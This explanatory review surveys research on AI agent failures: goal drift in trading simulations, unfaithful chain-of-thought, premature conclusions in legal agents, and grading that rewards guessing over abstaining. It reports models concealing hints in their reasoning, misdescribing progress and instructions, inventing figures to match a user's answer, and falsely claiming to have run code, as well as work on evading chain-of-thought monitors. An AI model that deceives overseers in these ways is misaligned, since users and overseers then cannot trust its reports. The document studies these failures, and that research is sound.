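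In runs recorded in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), some agents searched narrowly. They confirmed that a connection between services was working, which weakened their first idea, but did not check the other likely places, such as the configuration. Other agents correctly named both the faulty component and the cause, but had an evidence score of zero.

Sometimes the data don't point to a single cause. To find these cases, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) gives a second agent the correct answer and asks it to build a chain of evidence from the data. If it succeeds, the first agent reasoned badly. If it can't, the data may be ambiguous, and a confident diagnosis would be a guess even if it were correct. The same study found that when agents estimated when a fault began, they tended to rely on the boundaries of the time window given in the question, which aren't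 evidence of when the fault began.

### Legal agents that decide too early

Legal work makes similar errors easier to define, because lawyers have to show how the facts satisfy each part of a rule. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 3,414 problems in Chinese law. They separate mistakes about the law from mistakes in how the agent works, which they call procedural. The procedural errors include three that matter here:

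- **Premature closure.** The agent chooses a criminal charge before it has read all the facts, then cites only the laws that support that charge. Stating the conclusion first is fine if the agent goes on to consider the alternatives properly.
- **Skipped or merged steps.** The agent goes straight from the facts to "the defendant bears full liability", without explaining which legal conditions the facts meet.
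- **Self-contradiction.** The agent states that a contract is valid and later that one party can cancel it as unfair.

At least one procedural error appeared in 46% to 93% of runs, depending on the combination of model and software. These figures include errors of memory and tool use, so the rate for premature closure alone can be no higher. GPT-5.4 made procedural errors in 60% of runs in the ordinary agent loop and 46%, the lowest rate, with LawThinker, software that adds a separate stage for checking the first answer. Qwen3.5-9B's rate was 82% in the ordinary loop and 93%, the highest, with LawThinker. The extra stage lets a strong model catch mistakes, but a weak model may make further mistakes during the check itself.

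On questions with a definite answer, an average of 37% of correct answers came from runs that contained a procedural error. This share varied widely between models; it was 8% for GPT-5.4 in the ordinary loop and 85% for Qwen3.5-9B with LawThinker.

These rates are weak evidence about everyday legal questions. Among the questions with definite answers, Zhou and colleagues generally kept only those that six other models had failed in all four attempts. A language model also did the marking, and it agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of its decisions. Even a long run counts towards these rates if it contains a single error.

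### Reasons composed after the answer

An agent that reaches a conclusion too early may still write several pages of argument for it. The reasons appear before the conclusion, although the agent reached the conclusion first. This is hard to establish from the text alone, but researchers at Anthropic found clearer examples by tracing the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the same study that found the model's "known answer" features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the total, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the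 1. That method also gives 95, but it isn't what the researchers saw the model do. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and developed a different way of adding during training.

In the other example, the user asked for the result of a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and mentioned having got 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8, then presented the steps in the usual order.

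This second case is more worrying for agents because the model invented a fact, not just a description of its method. If the safety manager says the training course probably explains the fall, an agent could look for an intermediate finding that supports this, such as a drop in the kinds of injury the course covered. A made-up finding would look like the result of an analysis.

Both examples come from one fairly small model, and the tracing method works on a simplified copy of it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that such reasoning occurs but don't establish how often.

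### Why a fluent trace isn't a record

A model generates its reasoning trace one token at a time, just as it generates an answer. Before each token, it does a large amount of computation that never appears as words. Ordinary training does not check that the words describe this computation. A false account of a calculation can be as fluent as a true one, since both resemble explanations in the training text.

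The trace can still affect the answer, because the model's earlier text becomes input for what it generates next. But the effect needn't come from the text's meaning, as Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with the filler phrase showed. Yu and colleagues therefore separate whether a trace's statements are correct from whether they determined the answer. One can check the statements against the evidence, but to find out whether they determined the answer, one has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

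Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C or information in the prompt that appeared to reveal the official answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the trace mentioned using the hint, and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

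Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint. Both disclosed hints less often on harder questions. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

These models are from early 2025. A trace can leave out the hint and still contain only true statements about the subject, so the rates don't mean that 75% or 61% of the models' reasoning was false. But a reader who saw only the trace would misunderstand why the model chose C.

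### When the task needs the trace

The hints were so easy to use that a model could copy answer C without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this objection in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish traces that rationalise an answer from traces that the model needs to compute it. When they made tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read the trace. The models needed substantial help to hide it, such as detailed instructions from people.

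METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the objection more directly in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to decode. When a model couldn't use the hint without reasoning in writing, its trace almost always showed the decoding.

Training may matter too. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) examines how the instruction, the thinking, the written steps and the answer depend on one another. It reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers brought these dependencies closer to the ideal and reduced unfaithful reasoning, while models trained to imitate another model's reasoning kept the earlier weaknesses. In the Anthropic hint experiments, reinforcement learning also raised the disclosure rate at first, but it then levelled off well below 100%.

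The objection is convincing for long calculations. If the agent has to work out Northgate's accident rate from twelve monthly files without running code, it probably needs to write down the subtotals, and a reader can follow them. But deciding that the training course caused the fall takes almost no computation. The agent can decide that before it writes anything, so its stated reasons may show little about why it chose that explanation.

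The log of tool calls in an agent's trajectory is more reliable than the agent's account of its own thinking. If the agent writes in its report that it compared Northgate with Southgate, the log shows whether it opened Southgate's file.

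## Losing the goal during a long task

Goal drift happens when an agent starts with the right aim and loses it along the way. Suppose an agent sets out to explain why Northgate's accident rate fell. To compare the two years, it needs the accident records in one format, so it starts converting them. It finds inconsistent dates, then misspelt department names, then duplicate entries. Forty steps later, it delivers a clean spreadsheet and no explanation. Its log can show that it opened the right files, but not that it was still using them for the manager's purpose. The agent that polished the half-written report may instead have misunderstood the request from the start.

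### When a step becomes the goal

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal, which is what happened in the spreadsheet case. In one of the paper's examples, an agent needs several searches to answer a question. The first search identifies the actress the agent was looking for, but the agent runs three more searches on the same film instead of moving on. Something similar can happen in a team of agents, when one whose job is to check answers keeps rejecting correct ones.

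The researchers trained another agent to watch the run and step in when the work went off course. Across seven sets of questions, an untrained watcher raised scores by 1.84 points and a trained one by 6.66, with an average of less than one intervention per task. Intervening as often as possible raised the gain to 17.11 points. Some of the gain may be unrelated to drift, since a watcher rewarded for right answers can also learn to suggest better searches.

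### When the instruction loses its influence

Developers usually put an agent's standing instructions in a system prompt, text that comes before everything else. As the run goes on, more and more text builds up after it. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* studied the effect in a 2024 experiment with Llama 2 7B by measuring the model's attention, roughly the weight it gives to each piece of earlier text. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant within a reply but fell from one turn to the next. The model also drifted from its instructions over those turns, though this doesn't prove that the falling attention caused the drift.

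During a long task, models can stop following some instructions sooner than others. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models formatting rules in a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. Perhaps each reply with the number gave the model another example to copy, though Gamage didn't test this. Not every model has this problem, since Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rules. An agent may also be less likely to lose its main goal than a formatting rule.

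An instruction can also disappear from the context. When an agent's history gets too long, its software often replaces the older parts with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models with rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. The models never broke a rule while the full history was available, but broke rules in 30% of runs after summarisation. In a check of 81 of these runs, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 40% of those it had dropped. The problem didn't affect rules in a system prompt that the software left intact.

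*Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the agent can still access a requirement but the requirement no longer affects its next decision. Restoring text lost in a bad summary won't help with that.

### A trading simulation with two rival goals

To measure drift, researchers need a task in which each action clearly serves one goal or another. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built one around a fictional investment fund. The system prompt sets the agent's goal, which is either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which covers a quarter of a year, the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks, can look up their emissions, and buys or sells. The fast-growing stocks all have high emissions, so the agent can't serve both goals.

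The simulation puts four kinds of pressure on the agent. News articles report that competitors are doing better with the opposite strategy, and clients and staff send emails complaining about the fund's direction. Employees ask for help with unrelated technical problems. Once the agent starts to drift from its goal, news stories praise the change. None of these messages is a direct instruction to change the goal.

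Arike and colleagues compare each run with a baseline run without pressure. Their first score concerns purchases:

**GD(actions) = φ(baseline) − φ(test)**

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal. If it invests 80% this way in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. The second score concerns stocks that the agent should have sold:

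**GD(inaction) = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)**

This time ψ is the share of the final portfolio in stocks that don't suit the goal. An agent that ends with 50% in such stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline run, scores 0.45. Negative scores count as zero in both cases.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Under 30 quarters of pressure, the models scored 0.51–0.93 on purchases when their goal was profit and 0.25–0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that the assigned goal was their only one and that they should completely ignore the other. With the plain profit prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the two weaker models. This looks more like a broad reading of the instruction than forgetting, since a human fund manager might also respond to clients who demanded cleaner investments.

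A second test used the stricter wording and required a change of goal. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the agent had to notice for itself when that phase ended.

Drift generally increased with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, or about 15,000 tokens, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measured drift in its purchases in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters, or about 86,000 tokens, it was only slightly slow to sell. For each model, the 20 runs at a given length all continued from the same first phase, so an unusual first phase could have affected all of them.

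### Evidence that agents copy their own past

A longer first phase puts the system prompt further back, makes the portfolio more complicated, and adds more examples of the agent pursuing profit to the history. Arike and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes.

When the researchers kept the portfolio but deleted the history, drift no longer rose clearly with the length of the first phase, which rules out the complicated portfolio as the main cause. They then replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the system prompt can't fully explain it. But a repeated token is easy to ignore, and ordinary text of the same length might interfere more.

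To test for copying, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own messages and tool calls with meaningless strings. Agents drifted more when the history contained more of these strings. But an agent that copies gibberish doesn't use its tools and automatically gets a high drift score, so the test shows that agents imitate their past output, not that they take a goal from it. The models that had drifted most in the original test also tended to drift most in this one, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

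They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than from its own. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's first phase, its drift score for purchases rose above zero for the first time. Most of these differences weren't significant either.

### Taking over another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation to test newer models, some both with and without reasoning. They ran each model ten times for 30 quarters, giving it profit as its goal and pressuring it to cut emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models' drift scores stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

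The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten quarters. In a separate test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. The results varied widely:

| Model | Continuing GPT-4o mini's drifted run | After the system prompt reversed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently returned to the right goal | Switched reliably |
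| GPT-5 mini | Consistently returned to the right goal | Switched reliably |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched reliably |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took over the drift | Switched reliably |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Didn't consistently recover | Consistently kept the old goal |
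| Qwen3-235B | Took over the drift | Consistently kept the old goal |

The drift score here also differs from the earlier one. For a fully invested portfolio, it is the share of the money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. An agent can return to zero by selling those stocks, so its score depends heavily on whether it does. When models took over a GPT-4o mini run with a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the new goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old stocks.

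Unclear instructions may explain part of this. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that its budget included the money already invested. Without that sentence, an agent could reasonably think its job was to invest only the new money.

Giving the system prompt too little authority does not fully explain why models drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they had switched reliably when the system prompt changed.

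Drift also depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to go by medical need. When models took over a run that had already drifted from that goal, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

GPT-5 mini was steady in the trading simulation but did much worse in a programming test that Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. The system prompt instructed it to favour speed over an extra security check, while the code contained comments in favour of security. By the ninth of 12 tasks, it was breaking the speed rule in every run. When the system prompt required security and the comments favoured speed, it kept to the security rule. Models may therefore drift more easily towards values that their training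 has reinforced. But some of the comments in these experiments looked like official compliance notices, which an agent could mistake for newer instructions.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They compared small and medium-sized open models with GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on goal, in conversations of roughly eight to ten turns. They measured drift at turn t, Dₜ, as the KL divergence between the open model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

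They describe the change from one turn to the next with a recurrence:

**Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ**

The function g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder. The version fitted to data uses a straight line, a + bDₜ, for g. If b is negative, high drift tends to fall, and drift stops changing on average at D* = −a/b.

In an invented example, let a = 6 and b = −0.5, with no random variation. Starting from zero, drift rises to 6, then 9, then 10.5, and approaches 12. If it starts at 20, it falls to 16, then 14, and approaches the same level. A reminder that takes off 2 at every turn would lower the stable level from 12 to 8. A single reminder would reduce drift only temporarily, and drift would then move back towards 12.

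In one experiment, the models played customers with a fixed goal, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. This lowered average divergence by 6–12%. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character, and the average rating rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

The evidence that something pulls drift back is weaker. For Llama 3.1 70B, the fit gave a = 15.5 and b = −1.05, for a stable level of about 14.8. When b is close to −1, the next value barely depends on the current one, and random numbers around a fixed average would give the same slope. So the fit shows that drift didn't climb steadily, but not that the model corrected itself. With reminders, this model's estimated level rose to 15.7. Llama 3.1 8B's level fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but with b = −2.44. Taken literally, this would multiply any distance from the stable level by −1.44 each turn,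 so drift would swing ever more widely instead of settling.

These results and the trading studies measure different things, so they don't really conflict. A model can word its replies very differently from GPT-4.1 and still pursue the right goal. The trading scores measure where the agent puts its money, sometimes after it has spent dozens of quarters on another goal. Those scores can't exceed 1, so they have to level off eventually, but an agent whose score levels off at 0.9 has still lost its goal. The results could conflict on whether a longer history makes drift worse, but ten turns are too few to tell.

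### What a reminder should contain

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on reminders. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The study measured how far the models strayed from the character, which isn't the same as losing a goal. Repeating the full character description reduced this drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22–27%. Specific instructions about which behaviours to correct reduced it by 87%.

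The last figure may overstate the benefit, because the model that wrote the instructions saw ratings on the same scale used to measure drift. Giving reminders only after signs of drift worked no better than giving them on a fixed schedule, and no method eliminated drift.

The trading runs help explain the advantage of specific instructions. Several agents could name the right goal but didn't sell the old stocks. Restating the goal would give them no new information, but a list of stocks to sell might help.

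### From a wrong aim to a false statement

An agent can pursue the wrong aim without stating anything false. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o mini was supposed to maximise profit. It got the growth figures right and noted which stock had the highest expected growth, but bought a cleaner one and openly gave criticism of the fund as the reason. As with the polished report, whether this counts as a hallucination depends on the definition.

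But a changed goal can also affect what an agent reports, because progress is measured against the goal. The agent that drifted into cleaning Northgate's records can truthfully write that it has finished all the files. If it then reported that the investigation was complete, that report would be false.

One of Arike and colleagues' transcripts shows an agent misdescribing its progress. During the low-emissions phase, a tool had just returned a portfolio listing that showed more than half of the invested money in high-emission companies. The agent still wrote that the fund's value reflected "adherence to emissions minimization priorities". It then tried to buy two more high-emission stocks, which weren't available, and summed up the quarter as maintaining a low-emission focus.

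Agents also misdescribe their instructions. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and identified two poor stocks it could sell. It kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", despite an instruction in its system prompt to move old investments into better stocks. In another run, Qwen3-235B took over from GPT-4o mini and treated an emissions target that the fund had already met as its current goal.

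The agents' descriptions of their own goals are harder to interpret. At the end of each run that involved a change of goal, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was generally following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the assigned goal. After long first phases under pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named the rival goal or a mixture. Across models, these answers closely matched the drift scores. But the question was about the goal the agent was following, so a drifted agent that answers "profit" may be describing itself accurately. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku recited both phases of its instructions correctly, then said the fund had abandoned its environmental constraints, presenting its own drift as a change of policy.

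An agent's statement about the past can also be wrong even though it fits everything the agent can see. After the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning said it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". Its earlier purchases had followed the mandate in force at the time, but the researchers had overwritten the prompt that contained it.

An agent can also report false progress without changing its aim. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of items from software projects and checked each item automatically. If an agent finds 80 valid items, submits 20 of them twice and reports 100, it has overstated its progress by 20, perhaps only because it lost count. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of nine 100-item tasks in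 each test condition. Some runs can fail because the agent stops early, without making any false claim.

The trading transcripts show that drift and false descriptions can occur together, but they don't show that one causes the other. The false statement could come first, if an agent wrongly concludes that its mandate has changed and buys stocks accordingly. Or copying could cause both, since an agent with a history full of green purchases and remarks about sustainability may produce more of each. One test would be to give agents a history with the wrong purchases but no false statements and see whether false statements follow, but none of these studies tried this.

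## Training that rewards an answer over an admission

Training can give a model an aim that never matched the user's, whereas an agent whose goals drift loses an aim it once had. Developers can't measure how useful a model will be to every future user, so they reward something they can check, such as an answer that matches the key, a program that passes its tests or a report that a reviewer likes. These rewards usually favour what the user wants. But when the model can't do the task, the user needs to know that, and a convincing attempt may still earn the reward.

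In the Northgate example, suppose the 2024 accident rate is again missing from the files. If a grader during training checked reports like this one for a figure for each year, an explanation and a recommendation, but never opened the files, a report that invented a rate of 4.2 would get full marks, while one that pointed out the missing number and stopped there would get almost none. After enough of this training, the model would tend to make up the number, though nobody wanted it to. The model's "aim" here means only what training has shaped it to produce, which need not involve anything like a plan to fool a grader.

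### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem explains why base models make false statements, have a second argument about why later training doesn't get rid of them. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

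**p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p**

Abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is 1/365.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 40. Model B guesses and gets four of them right. B scores 64 and A scores 60, although B has made 36 false statements and A none.

Now let each wrong answer cost L points. The expected score for answering becomes p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above some threshold t can solve for the penalty:

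**L = t/(1 − t)**

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the accident formula uses a multiplier of 200,000. Under right-or-wrong marking, answering has an expected score of 0.6, so the agent should answer. With a penalty of 3, the expected score falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it were 80% sure, the expected score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and it should answer. Even a penalty of 1 reverses the order of the two models above, since A still scores 60 but B drops to 64 − 36 = 28.

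Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined mark answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, a language model grades replies on a scale, and it may rate "I don't know" below a reply that contains hallucinations. On SWE-bench, one of the nine, a programming agent that reports that a problem description is too vague to act on gets the same zero as one that submits broken code. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still score points when the search finds nothing.

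The derivation shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not that real models guess for this reason. Developers don't normally train a model on the tests themselves. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose their data, methods and the model they release. This is plausible but hard to check from outside a company.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

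A penalty can change a model's answers during a test only if the model is told about it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore propose an "open rubric", in which the question includes the marking scheme. The scheme can set a penalty for wrong answers or give partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

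They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. They also added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether the answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

Without a stated rubric, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, because some of the answers it held back were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers included the rubric in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers changed the method there, having the model pick the better of its two answers.

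The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Incentives alone don't easily explain this. The models were told the scoring rules and still answered too often, so they must have overestimated their chances of being right or had a habit of answering that an instruction couldn't override. Training that marks answers only as right or wrong could have produced that habit.

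Open rubrics can also make comparisons between models fairer. On ordinary SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answers nearly everything, while GPT-5-mini often abstains. But o4-mini also gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. When the questions include the marking rules, GPT-5-mini becomes more accurate than o4-mini.

### How often leading models guess

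Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a knowledge test with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no web search or other tools. They were told to answer only if confident, and that it was better to abstain than to be wrong.

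Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number that are partly correct (here a count, not a probability) and a the number of abstentions. The two main measures are:

**Net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)**

**Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)**

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. It covers only the questions the model failed to get right, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to those instead of a partial answer or none. The share of all questions that each model got wrong follows from the published figures, and appears here in the third column:

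| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), original | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4, original | 39% | about 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, original | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5, original | 65.4% | about 22% | 63.6% | about 43 |
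| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67.2% | about 24% | 72.6% | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 answered roughly half of the questions wrong, despite the instruction to abstain when unsure.

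The two Fable models illustrate the scoring argument. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5, and that its right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, leaving the net score unchanged. Right-or-wrong marking would put Fable 5.1 ahead, while a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer would put it behind and give both models negative scores, unless they answered differently once they knew about the penalty. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

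Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Fable 5.2 still leads. It gets only about 12% of the questions wrong, but its hallucination rate is 57% (12/21) because the rate is measured only over the 21% of questions it doesn't get right. The rate can rise even when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a right answer, its rate would rise to 60% (12/20).

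Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original questions, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The question sets differ, but a change this large suggests that developers have a lot of control over how readily a model guesses. Caution doesn't make a model knowledgeable, though, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B.

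Leaderboards are also starting to include abstention in their scores. In its October 2026 Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although tests of other abilities make up the other 85% of the index.

### Reinforcement learning and refusals

Test scores influence training indirectly, but in outcome-based reinforcement learning the score is the training signal. A model attempts the same problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Many versions compare each attempt's score with the average for all the attempts at that problem.

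Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. One guess is right, five are wrong and two attempts end in "I don't know". If the right answer scores one point and the rest score none, the average is 1/8. The lucky guess is 7/8 above the average, and every other attempt is 1/8 below it. Training therefore discourages each "I don't know" as much as each wrong answer.

If a problem has no answer and the grading gives no credit for noticing this, all eight of the model's attempts score zero. None is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Any change in how it treats unanswerable questions has to carry over from training on answerable ones.

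*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems written with missing or ambiguous information, which a model should decline to solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced refusal rates, in some cases by 80% or more, and the models confidently answered problems that had no answer. When the researchers made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the models for recognising them, the models regained much of their ability to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. The benefit extended to factual questions.

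These results suggest that a model can reason well and still be honest about its limits. Its honesty depended on whether the training ever rewarded an admission. For the Northgate agent, such training would include some practice tasks with missing files and give full marks for reporting the gap.

*The Reasoning Trap* found that models invented more tools after reinforcement learning, and its results on remedies are less encouraging. Its tests gave the model either no tools or only irrelevant ones, so the right response was to explain that it couldn't do the job. Better prompts and extra training on preferred responses reduced the invented calls but also made the models less useful. That extra training came after the reinforcement learning, whereas Song and colleagues changed the mix of problems during it, which may explain why their remedy did less harm to performance.

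### A model that claimed to run code

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without giving it any tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. When users questioned the results, it made up more claims to defend them. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer.

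The researchers first noticed this in their own conversations with the model. To study it at scale, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the user and try to draw out similar claims, then used automated classifiers to find false claims in the transcripts. OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims more often than its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Because Claude was trying to elicit the behaviour, the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

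Transluce proposed several causes without testing them against one another. Some could affect any language model. In the training text, many people describe running code on their laptops. Human raters may have rewarded confident accounts they couldn't check. Models also tend to go along with what a user seems to assume, and a user who asks "what did you get when you ran it?" seems to assume that the model ran the code.

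Two of the proposed causes apply more to reasoning models than to other models. The first is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which does not reward a model for admitting that it cannot solve a problem. If o3 did most of its training with a code tool, it may also have learned to act as though it always had one. The second is that OpenAI's software removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns before the next message. When a user asked how o3 had arrived at a number, the model could no longer read that reasoning, so it could either admit this or make up a plausible explanation.

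This last cause also applies to any agent whose software summarises its history, since users can still ask about work no longer in its context. If its training has never rewarded the reply "I no longer have a record of that", it will probably describe what an agent like it would have done.

### Whether better reasoning brings more hallucination

o3 also contributed to a broader worry. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document about the models' testing and safety, OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. Many people concluded that models hallucinate more as they get better at reasoning.

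OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more right ones and more wrong ones. The two Fable models showed the same pattern, which concerns how willing a model is to answer, not how well it reasons. o3 and o1 also differed in their training data, rewards and much else, so we can't tell from their scores which difference was responsible.

The length of the answers can mislead in a similar way. If each claim from two models has a 5% chance of being wrong, independent of the other claims, a model that makes 10 claims per answer will have at least one error in about 40% of its answers, compared with 64% for a model that makes 20. Counting answers with errors would make the second model look less reliable, even though the two models' claims are equally likely to be correct.

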